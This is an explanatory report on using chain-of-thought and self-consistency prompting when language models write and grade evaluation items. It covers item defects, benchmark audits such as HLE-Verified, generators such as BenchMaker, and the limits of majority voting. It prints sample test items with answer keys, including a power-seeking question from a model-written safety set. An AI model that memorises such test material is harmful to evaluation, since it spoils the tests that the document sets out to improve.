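# Chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompting for machine-generated evaluation content, and their limits

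## Machine-written evaluation content and what coherence means

Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency prompting are two techniques for getting more dependable output from a language model. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate reasoning before its final output. Self-consistency prompting has the model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed both to help models answer questions, but many now apply them when a model writes a test's questions, answer keys, worked solutions and simulated situations, or grades the responses. Such material can go wrong in several different ways, and a technique that fixes one kind of error may not fix the others.

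A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. A prompt is the text a user supplies, usually an instruction or question, sometimes with examples. The model extends the prompt one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. It adds the new token to the text before the next step, so a single different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

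A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the highest-scoring token. Real Python, a website for programmers, explains that the software divides each score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. With scores z and temperature T, token i has probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random.

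In principle, a model at temperature 0 should give the same text every time, but it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, engineers sent one model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", after which the texts diverged further. The differences arose because computers round when they add, so the order of addition slightly changes a sum, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. Once the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

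Users of newer models may be unable to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 7, 2026, a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anyone who draws repeated samples from such a model has to accept the variety that the vendor's setting gives.

### Items, scenarios, labels and scores

Machine-written evaluation content comes in three kinds. An item is a test question with any context or answer options it needs, a key (the answer the test counts as correct), often a rationale that explains the key, and tags for topic or difficulty. A scenario is a simulated situation in which testers watch how a model behaves. For example, testers might give the model the role of purchasing assistant, a mailbox and a payment tool, and include an invoice that exceeds the budget. A scenario may have no key, but its messages, dates and tool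 outputs have to be consistent with one another. Labels and scores are verdicts on existing text, such as "correct", "harmful" or "7 out of 10". A language model that gives them is called a judge. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), reports that 17.1% use a judge for at least some of their scoring and 3.1% use only a judge.

Models have been writing evaluation items at scale since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Their data includes Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk set, which has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. A model wrote about two-thirds of them, with crowd workers spot-checking its output, and people wrote the rest. The questions test for inclinations, so the answer key marks the choice that exhibits a given behaviour. For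 example, one question is whether the model will ever be able to check its own code without human double-checking, and the key marks the answer that proposes starting today as power-seeking.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from the summer 2024 cohort of a research training programme, re-examined the set and found wrong answer keys, missing questions and missing answer choices. It also found that Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions in that category and 88% of the model-written ones, so two sets built to measure the same trait would have led a reader to opposite conclusions. With questions from a newer model, the average gap narrowed to two or three percentage points, but only after the prompts steered the model towards the topics in the human set. The human-written questions were not clearly better, since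 a judge rated them 7.2 out of 10 on average, against 8.1 for the model-written ones.

### Why models now write so many tests

The obvious reason to have models write evaluation content is that it saves time and money. Anthropic reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that models produced evaluations in minutes where people needed days or months. It gave the example of BBQ, a test of social bias that took eight people six months to build. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) reduced the price of a multiple-choice item to half a US cent and the time to 0.38 minutes.

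The other reason is that old tests become less useful. *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026) lists the usual complaints about fixed test sets: strong models soon get nearly everything right, the questions leak into training data (contamination), and replacements are expensive. The best-known recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that developers had used since August 2024 to report progress. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the set because of growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about one in six tasks overall, had tests that rejected working solutions.

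Models can write new questions on demand, and already do so in large volumes. Zheng and Liu had several models write 16,700 items and kept about 15,000 after filtering. The system in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) builds a whole benchmark from a plain-language request, and its developers used it to make 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. GPT-6.1-Sol constructed the items and was one of the two judges that rated them. Human reviewers looked at 50 items per benchmark. Such arrangements are a concern in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, because a test that models help to make, take and mark may miss weaknesses they share.

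The quality of machine-written test items depends heavily on whether people correct them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from a dozen Icelandic test sets. Fewer than half of the sampled items were valid in a set that a model had written from Wikipedia articles and nobody had corrected. One question asked which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal, but the article was about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and mentioned no Sigurjón. The answer key named Salvör's parents. A similar set that people had corrected by hand did much better. The annotators often knew which sets were machine-written, which may have influenced their judgments, but they also faulted a supposedly human translation in which the country Turkey was translated as the bird.

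Valid items can still make a poor test. *SHELF* (2026) reports that Gill and colleagues had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension sets. The new items met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals.

### One item and five ways to break it

A small example makes the defects easier to keep apart.

> A jacket costs €80. A shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now?
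>
> (A) €70  (B) €75  (C) €80  (D) €85
>
> **Key:** B
>
> **Rationale:** A quarter of €80 is €20, so the price rises to €100. A quarter of €100 is €25, so it falls to €75.
>
> **Difficulty tag:** easy

This item is sound. Each row below changes one part of it and leaves the others as they are.

| Defect | Change | Do the parts contradict one another? | Are the question and key still good? |
|---|---|---|---|
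| Wrong key | The key becomes C | Yes, the rationale gives €75 | No |
| No correct option | Option B becomes €76 | Yes, no option matches the rationale | No |
| Two correct options | Option D becomes "€5 less than at the start" | No, the rationale fits both B and D | No, D is right but earns no mark |
| Rationale supports another option | The rationale takes a quarter of €80 both times and ends at €80 | Yes, the key is €75 | Yes |
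| Wrong difficulty tag | The tag becomes "hard" | Not in a way that reading alone can settle | Yes |

A wrong key penalises test-takers who get the sum right. A bad rationale does not affect a score that depends only on the chosen letter, but it will mislead anyone who studies the worked solution or trains a model on it.

The difficulty tag is effectively a forecast, and it may carry almost no information even when it looks plausible beside its question. Yuan and colleagues asked a model to write language-understanding questions at set levels of difficulty, then compared those levels with the questions' real difficulty, measured as the average error rate of a group of models. The rank correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none) was 0.021. When the model instead rated the difficulty of finished questions, the correlation rose only to 0.089.

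### Coherence, item validity and faithfulness

An item or scenario is coherent when its parts do not contradict one another. A valid item must be well defined and have a correct key. The table includes an example of each property without the other. The item with two correct options is coherent but invalid, while the one with the faulty rationale is incoherent, though its question and key still work.

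The more troublesome case is an item whose parts all support the same mistake. Suppose the jacket question has C as its key and this rationale: "The price goes up by 25% and down by 25%. Equal changes cancel, so the jacket costs €80 again." The rationale and the key both give €80, which is among the options, so a check would find no contradictions. Yet the answer is wrong, because the cut applies to a larger sum than the rise did, and a test-taker who correctly answers €75 loses the mark. Models can easily produce such items because they write each part as a continuation of the text before it. Yuan and colleagues' generator, for example, writes the question first, then the rationale, then the options and the key, so an error in the rationale can carry over into the key. More consistent writing then leaves a proofreader fewer signs of the error.

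Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. For example, a model might answer the original jacket question with B and write out the correct arithmetic, but it would have chosen B anyway because B was the key in every example in its prompt. The item is valid, and the rationale is mathematically sound and coherent with the key, but it is unfaithful. Conversely, a model that reached €80 by cancelling the percentages, and wrote that it did so, has given a faithful account of an error. Checking the arithmetic can't show whether the reasoning is faithful, so tests of faithfulness need experiments on the model itself.

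The rest of this report uses "faithfulness" only in the sense defined above. Yuan and colleagues use the word differently, to mean that an item is well defined and has a correct answer, which is item validity.

### A human-written exam, part by part

Human-written questions have these defects too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields, and developers often cite scores on it as evidence of progress. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited it in *HLE-Verified*, with separate verdicts on each item's problem, answer and rationale. Outside specialists judged these parts, strong models attempted the problems repeatedly, and in-house experts made the decisions. They passed 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections that kept the question's purpose, and in-house experts chose or combined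 them to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the evidence or expertise to settle them was missing.

Some of the 1,143 items needed only a better rationale, so this figure is not a count of wrong keys. The separate verdicts are more informative than the totals. Among the mathematics items that did not pass at the first stage, over 92% had a valid problem statement, but only 59.6% had a valid answer, and 65.9% had an invalid rationale. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly could not reach a verdict. When they did identify a defect in an answer, it was usually an incorrect key rather than an incomplete or vague answer.

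One of the corrected items is a real example of the problem illustrated by the €80 jacket. It concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model fills both roles. The original key was "less than 1", and the rationale attributed this to small numerical differences between routines on the graphics chip. Such differences exist, and rounding of this kind split the Feynman answers. But the question was about the algorithm, which accepts a token with probability min(1, p_target/p_draft). With identical models this is exactly 1, so the key and the rationale were both wrong even though they agreed with each other.

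The repairs raised scores substantially. On text-only items with a corrected problem or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.44% to 52.48%, and the other models gained roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. Across all text-only items, GPT-5.2 went from 33.35% to 43.3%. Much of the models' apparent failure was due to errors in the exam. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because models also suggested repairs, and a few keys may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. However, experts had the final say, and Zhai and colleagues did not accept high agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct.

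## Chain of thought in writing test items

When a model writes a test item, it can use chain of thought to plan the question, to solve it, or to check each part before starting the next. Prompts often combine these uses, though they serve different purposes. All three work because the model's earlier text affects its later text.

### Why the solution should come before the key

For the question about the €80 jacket, a model that writes the rationale before the key works out that the price rises to €100 and then falls to €75. Because €75 is then already in the text, any key other than B would be an unlikely continuation. If the model writes the key first, it has to choose a letter without any worked steps to draw on. If it chooses C, €80, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the jacket costs €80, such as "equal changes cancel".

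With q for the question, r for the rationale and k for the key, the two orders divide the work like this:

- rationale first: P(r | q) × P(k | q, r)
- key first: P(k | q) × P(r | q, k)

For any single joint distribution over rationales and keys, the two products are equal. They can differ for a language model because it does only a limited amount of computation per token. If the model chooses the key k directly from q, it has to do the whole calculation within the computation for one or two tokens, whereas if it has already written the rationale r, it only has to copy a result.

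*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear example of a model returning to its early answer after its own calculation had refuted it. In the problem, one litre spills from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The model must find how much water is in the resulting 24 litres. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, worked through the steps and got the correct answer of 15 litres. Llama-3.1-8B opened with "16 liters" and then started to explain. It reached 15 almost at once, but then subtracted the spilled litre a second time and, after more muddled arithmetic, came back to 16. The researchers picked this problem to bring out the difference between the models, and Llama does write good solutions to others.

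Putting the rationale first makes the key agree with the rationale, even when the rationale is wrong. The printed order matters less for a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought without prompting), since it can solve the question before it prints any part of the item. But whoever runs the generator can't count on the model doing so, and asking for the rationale first takes almost no extra effort.

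### What an explicit prompt still adds

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues put a few hand-written step-by-step solutions into the prompt and the model imitated them on a new problem. This is called few-shot prompting. Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped without any examples, which is zero-shot prompting. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the generic sentence often helped less than examples written for the task, and both methods needed a sufficiently large model. At the time, models tended to answer straight away unless something in the prompt stopped them.

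Many newer models write out steps anyway, so asking for them makes less difference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Pushkin and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised Mathstral's score from 83.8% to 86.1% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, the least specialised of the three, rose from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral did worse with worked examples from the dataset than with no examples, never scoring above 74.2% with them. Cheng, Pan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, likewise found that worked examples did not improve on a plain step-by-step prompt for the Qwen2.5 series.

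These are small models that predate reasoning models. For reasoning models, OpenAI's guide *Reasoning best practices*, which gives o3 and o4-mini as examples, says step-by-step instructions are unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance. Researchers at DeepSeek raised a similar concern about worked examples. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) disputes this, arguing that examples in the prompt improve reasoning models' performance and reduce overthinking.

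Later measurements suggest the vendor's advice is too general. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models follow long online discussions, compared 18 models with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The average gain was only 2.4 percentage points, but Gemini-2.5-Pro, which already reasons by default, gained 9.9 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 gained 8.3, while several others barely changed or got worse. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, found an even wider spread. On one level of its test, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. Anyone generating items therefore has to test the prompt on the model they intend to use.

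Some of the losses in the spatial study seem to come from constraints on the output. The models had to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, within a limited number of tokens. On the hardest level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points when asked to reason, apparently because the reasoning used up tokens that the JSON needed. Pushkin and colleagues ran into a related problem. After one worked example, a program that looked for the dataset's answer format scored Qwen2.5 at 3.0%. When they asked the model for its final number instead, the score was 86.9%. Test items nearly always must follow a fixed format, so a generator needs room to reason outside it. A drop in usable items may have nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning.

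### Planning the question and solving it

Solving a problem while writing it can be easier than solving it from scratch. For example, someone who multiplies 89 by 97 and then asks for the prime factors of 8,633 already knows the answer. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, used this idea to generate training questions for language models.

Yu and colleagues' template for questions with a checkable answer includes two existing questions as seeds. The model must write a new, self-contained question that draws on the seeds without copying them and is about as hard. The answer has to be a single unambiguous value, or something else a program can verify in one step, such as yes or no. The model must then "reason step by step", solve its own question, and print the question and final answer between fixed markers so software can separate them. The version without reasoning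 omits only the words "reason step by step". Yu and colleagues also describe the model analysing the seeds and planning before it writes, but the template has no instruction to write a plan, so any planning has to happen in the model's own reasoning.

In a comparison of the methods, Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 questions with each. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a less skilled related model, was then trained on each set and tested on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Without this training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 36.1%.

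| What the generator reasoned about | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.5 | 9.8 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| The answer only | 81.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| The question and the answer | 84.9 | 20.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 53.0 |
| The question only, with answers produced separately | 84.3 | 20.2 | 65.5 | 43.7 | 53.4 |

Reasoned answers give the largest gain, from 42.7% to 49.5%. Reasoning about the question adds about 3.5 points more. Surprisingly, the average does not fall in the last row, which removes the supposed advantage of solving a problem while writing it. This evidence suggests that the benefit came from better questions and reasoned answers, and that it didn't matter whether the model produced them together.

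Better questions helped little without good answers. When Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the answers, the trained model averaged 42.5% with the reasoned questions and 42.2% with the unreasoned ones. When Qwen3-4B again supplied the answers, with only 893 questions per set, the gap was about two points.

Planning is clearer in tasks without an answer key, such as writing requests. The template for these has the model list what two seed prompts have in common, plan a new prompt, and follow the plan. Judge models compared responses from models trained on the resulting prompts with those of other models. The average win rate was 53.9%, against 47.4% for models trained on prompts written without reasoning. A shorter template, with only an instruction to write a chain of thought before the new prompt, led to a 46.6% win rate, so the instruction to reason helped here only when it specified what to reason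 about.

All these scores measure the trained model's performance, not item validity, and they can be high even when some items are invalid. In the kind of training that Yu and colleagues used for mathematics, the model makes 16 attempts at a question and learns from the contrast between attempts that match the key and attempts that don't. If the key is wrong and no attempt matches it, there is no contrast, and the item does little harm. In a test, however, everyone who answered the same item correctly would be marked wrong. The closest thing to evidence about the keys is how often the answer written with the question matched the majority of the model's later attempts. This happened 646 times in 5,000 without reasoning and 2,926 times with it, but a match can be wrong, and a mismatch can come from a sound but difficult question.

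### Human ratings of a chain of prompts

Someone has to read the items to judge their quality. Sosnovsky, He and Bekema, in *From concepts to learning objectives to questions*, had eight people with subject or teaching expertise rate 80 questions that GPT-5 had written from two sections of a statistics textbook. The system they tested splits the planning over several prompts. One extracts the section's concepts with short definitions, and another weights each concept from 0 to 1 by its importance. For concepts above 0.5, the model picks verbs that describe what a student should be able to do with them, such as "identify" or "explain", and turns these into learning objectives. It then writes one multiple-choice and one fill-in-the-blank question for each objective.

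Three simpler methods used the same material. The first used a plain prompt to generate questions directly from the section. The second supplied the list of concepts but no objectives. The third used one long prompt with instructions to follow all the steps internally, which is close to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

Answerability, meaning that an item has only one possible correct answer, was the rating most relevant to item validity. On a five-point scale, the chain of prompts averaged 4.63, the long single prompt 4.14, the concept list 4.01 and the plain prompt 3.91. The chain's 0.72-point advantage over the plain prompt was statistically clear (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.20), and the raters agreed well on this criterion. The chain also beat the long prompt on a combined quality score, by 4.25 to 3.92. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the separate prompts seem to have added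 something that its own reasoning did not.

One possible explanation is that a model follows its plan more closely when it writes out a list of objectives, whereas a model told to plan internally can skip steps. But the concept list was also written down, and the questions based on it rated slightly lower on the combined score than those from the plain prompt (3.80 against 3.86). An intermediate step evidently has to contain something the question needs. The study is small, with 20 questions per method from one textbook, and answerability is only part of item validity, since a question can have exactly one right answer and still have the wrong answer marked as correct in the key.

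### Checking each part before the next

BenchMaker, the generator by Yuan and colleagues, has the model check each part of an item before writing the next. If the model finds an error, it goes back to the beginning.

One of BenchMaker's published items shows why the timing of a check could matter. It asks for the smallest positive integer that is divisible by 6, 10 and 15 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The smallest number divisible by all three is 30, which is 4 × 7 + 2, so the key is 30. Suppose the model had wrongly calculated that 30 leaves no remainder. It would have moved on to 60, which leaves none, and then to 90, which leaves 2. The options include 90, so the finished item would have looked correct with the wrong key. A check right after the rationale would cover only a few lines of arithmetic, before the model had written options and a key that agree with the mistake.

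Yuan and colleagues tested the generator's components by adding them one at a time, with GPT-4o mini writing items in the style of MATH, a human-written set of competition problems. A different model, Qwen-Plus, judged each item's validity from 0 to 1. They had noticed that the judge marked items down when it wrote a longer analysis, even on human-written items that they assumed were all sound, so they corrected for length with a regression:

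score of generator i = βᵢ + β_len × (length of the judge's analysis) + error

Yuan and colleagues scaled the corrected scores, βᵢ, so that the human benchmark gets 1.0, which means a generator can score above 1. A plain prompt scored 0.665. The score was 0.623 after two changes intended to make the items more varied. Adding step-by-step checking then raised it to 0.924, at almost no extra cost per item.

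The plain prompt already asked for the rationale before the options and the key, but that order alone still left items well short of the human standard. Most of the improvement came from checking, and the timing of the checks mattered too. Yuan and colleagues also had the model review and revise each finished item, which helped a little in mathematics and hardly at all on broader knowledge questions.

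The jump to 0.924 calls for caution because it rests on one model's assessment of another model's work. The items also got easier, and the error rate of a group of test models on the hardest fifth fell from 0.628 to 0.557. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong keys had been making the models look worse than they were, which is plausible and is what happened with Humanity's Last Exam. But a model that throws out whatever it can't verify will also throw out sound questions that are hard for it, which would lower the error rate too. The correlation between models' scores on the generated items and their scores on the human benchmark rose only from 0.778 to 0.803.

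In a human review of 80 items from the complete system, which has further components for validity and difficulty, Yuan and colleagues found three items with wrong keys and three with no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty. The judge model flagged five items, including three of these six, and missed the other three.

### How far a model can check its own writing

Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models had difficulty judging their own earlier answers to difficult questions. BenchMaker's result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the model only has to detect that something is wrong with an item and start over, rather than repair it, and it doesn't have to catch every bad item.

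A little arithmetic makes the point. Let f be the share of drafts that are faulty, d the share of faulty drafts that the check rejects, and a the share of sound drafts that it rejects by mistake. The faulty share among the items that survive is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Even a mediocre check can reduce the share of faulty items. If 30% of drafts are faulty and the check catches half of them while rejecting 10% of the sound ones, 19% of the surviving items are faulty. If the check rejects faulty and sound drafts at the same rate, the share stays at 30% no matter how many drafts it discards. The check therefore helps only if the model can tell its bad items from its good ones. Errors that come from a mistaken belief should be the hardest to catch, because the same belief will probably affect the check.

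Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, examined how ten models judge their own output. In each of 12 tests, which together cover 491 concepts, a model writes something to a specification and then judges whether the result meets it. They call the match between the two steps "self-consistency", but "generator-evaluator agreement" is clearer because "self-consistency" also refers to voting over repeated samples, which is unrelated. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is correct, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new question. For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and leave 8, 9 and 10 as options. A model can make the edit properly and then fail to choose "none of the above".

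In four of the tests, the model answers a question, adds a correct, wrong or incomplete explanation as instructed, and then has to recognise which kind it wrote. Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled agreement so that 0 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect. Across all models, agreement was 0.66 for correct answers with correct explanations and 0.58 for correct answers with wrong ones. For correct answers with incomplete explanations it was −0.08, no better than guessing. A low score can mean that the model wrote the wrong kind of explanation, so the score doesn't isolate the model's ability to check its work. Either way, a model's approval of its own explanation is weak evidence that no step is missing.

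The models also differed in ways that have little to do with capability. For correct answers with wrong explanations, GPT-4o's judgments always agreed with each other, while GPT-5, a later and stronger model, had an agreement score of −0.05.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models that agree with themselves more are also more reliable, by measuring how often each model repeated medical errors from a collection confirmed by physicians. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the errors, even after allowing for their accuracy on a standard medical exam. In the fitted statistical model, a rise of 0.1 in agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating an error. The pattern held only between models; within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict where the errors were. The study covered ten models and had no experimental manipulation, so it can't show that agreement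 causes errors, and some models may simply tend to answer "yes" to any question about their own work. But it doesn't support treating a generator's approval of its own items as evidence that they are valid.

### What the remaining errors do to a ranking

Yuan and colleagues argue formally that a few faulty items may not matter if the aim is only to rank models. Let K be the share of faulty items, and let a and b be the accuracies of models A and B on the sound ones. If both models match the faulty keys at the same rate p, A's observed score is (1 − K)a + Kp and B's is (1 − K)b + Kp. The difference is (1 − K)(a − b), so the gap shrinks slightly and the order stays the same.

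The assumption that p is equal would be reasonable if the faulty keys were random, but it is the weak point. Faulty keys that have survived a model's own checks are more likely to be mistakes the model accepts as correct, and a closely related model may well accept them too. For example, if K is 7.5%, the rate from the manual check, and A is related to the generator, A might match 60% of the faulty keys and B only 20%. The faulty items would then give A an advantage of three points. If B is truly better by two points, A would still come out ahead by a little over one.

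## Self-consistency: voting over repeated samples

In self-consistency prompting, the model solves a question several times from scratch, and software counts the answers. This differs from asking the model to approve its own answer key, when it may only repeat its mistake. The count's usefulness depends on what it measures and how the software decides whether two answers are the same.

### The algorithm

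Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with a short, fixed answer. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample n outputs at a temperature above 0. Output i contains some reasoning rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ.
3. Set the reasoning aside and return the most frequent answer:

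â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if output i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. An answer can win without a majority. The winning answer's share of the votes is the agreement rate.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer by different routes while mistakes lead to different answers.

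On the GSM8K word problems, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single answer at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. That was a very large gain in 2022, though stronger models have less room to improve. Accuracy usually levelled off quickly as samples were added, so Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the output scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally. They also found that the model was more often correct on questions where its samples agreed more, which is the basis for using agreement to filter answer keys.

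The vote doesn't check the reasoning. In another example, two sampled solutions correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but gave population figures that were not quite right. Anyone who takes a rationale from a winning sample still has to check it.

### What the vote estimates

A model can reach the same answer through many different chains of thought. The total probability of an answer a to a question q is the sum over all of them:

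P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r, a | q)

Each answer's share of the votes is an estimate of this probability, and the estimate improves with more samples. The vote therefore tends towards the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for all candidate answers to find the winning answer with fewer samples, but that answer can still be wrong.

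The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, where each sample is independently correct with probability p. For an odd number of votes n, the majority is correct with probability

Σⱼ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n samples are correct. For five votes and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, or 68% in total.

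| Chance that one sample is correct | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

These figures apply to a single question, so a model's average accuracy on a test is not enough to predict the gain. If a model scores 60% because it always gets six questions in ten right and always gets the other four wrong, voting would leave its score at 60%. Voting improves the score on questions where the model's answers vary and the correct one is the most common.

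With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even when its probability is well below half. Suppose it has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each. Most samples are wrong, yet with enough votes the correct answer will almost certainly win. If one wrong answer has 0.4 instead, the correct answer will almost certainly lose, although each sample still has a 30% chance of being correct.

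Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example in which eight of 20 stored responses are correct and the vote uses nine of the 20, chosen at random. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is correct 97.8% of the time. The two cases look the same in a log that records only whether each response was correct.

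Li and Long (2026) set out limits for both situations in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. Let m be the number of possible answers and Δ the difference in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one.

- If the correct answer leads by Δ, the vote is wrong with probability at most (m − 1) exp(−nΔ²/2).
- If a wrong answer leads by Δ, the vote is right with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2).

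In the example with seven scattered wrong answers, Δ is 0.2, and the first formula gives a chance of error below 5% at 250 votes. This is only an upper limit, and the true chance is far smaller. In the example with a strong wrong answer, Δ is 0.1, and after 1,000 votes the correct answer has less than a 1% chance of winning. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ², so half the lead requires about four times as many samples.

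In practice, a wrong answer often wins the vote. Li and Long drew nine samples for each of the competition problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these cases, none of the samples contained the correct answer, so no method of counting votes could have found it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for questions on which a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that wrong answers also match each other more often when a model reasons.

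### When two answers count as the same

Even short answers need processing before software can count them. "€75", "75 euros" and "75.00" should all count as votes for the same answer. Gui and colleagues show that voting accuracy can depend heavily on this step. On MATH-500 outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a rule that read only the last boxed expression found no usable answer in 36.5% of outputs, and voting accuracy was 37.36%. When a mathematical checker read the same outputs, voting accuracy was 54.92%.

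Outputs without a usable answer are another source of error. They can count as abstentions or as a separate group that competes with the real answers in the vote. On one collection of tasks, where 22.64% of outputs were unusable, this choice changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

Much evaluation content, such as rationales, questions and simulated emails, has no short answer to extract. Two samples will almost never match word for word, so every output would get one vote. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, each with its own definition of agreement.

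### Universal self-consistency

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the counting software with the model itself. The model writes several responses, usually eight, then receives them all in a second prompt with an instruction to select the most consistent one. The model therefore decides what counts as agreement. If the answer is a list of names, for example, it might select the list whose entries recur most often in the others, even if no two lists are identical.

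On GSM8K, where ordinary voting is possible, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with ordinary voting, compared with 85.7% for a single answer at temperature 0. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, universal self-consistency raised the share of PaLM 2-L's free-text answers rated truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%. A trained model gave these ratings, and it matched human ratings about 90–95% of the time.

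However, the model may count badly or select a response for some other reason. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose among 16 responses instead of eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. Consistency was evidently not the best criterion for summarizing government reports, since asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one raised the overlap with expert summaries from 40.2 to 42.4.

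Later tests on newer models were less favourable. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) measured how often the selected response belonged to the largest group of agreeing responses. The figures below are averages over seven benchmarks, with ten responses per question.

| Model | Random choice | Universal self-consistency |
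|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.2% | 90.1% |

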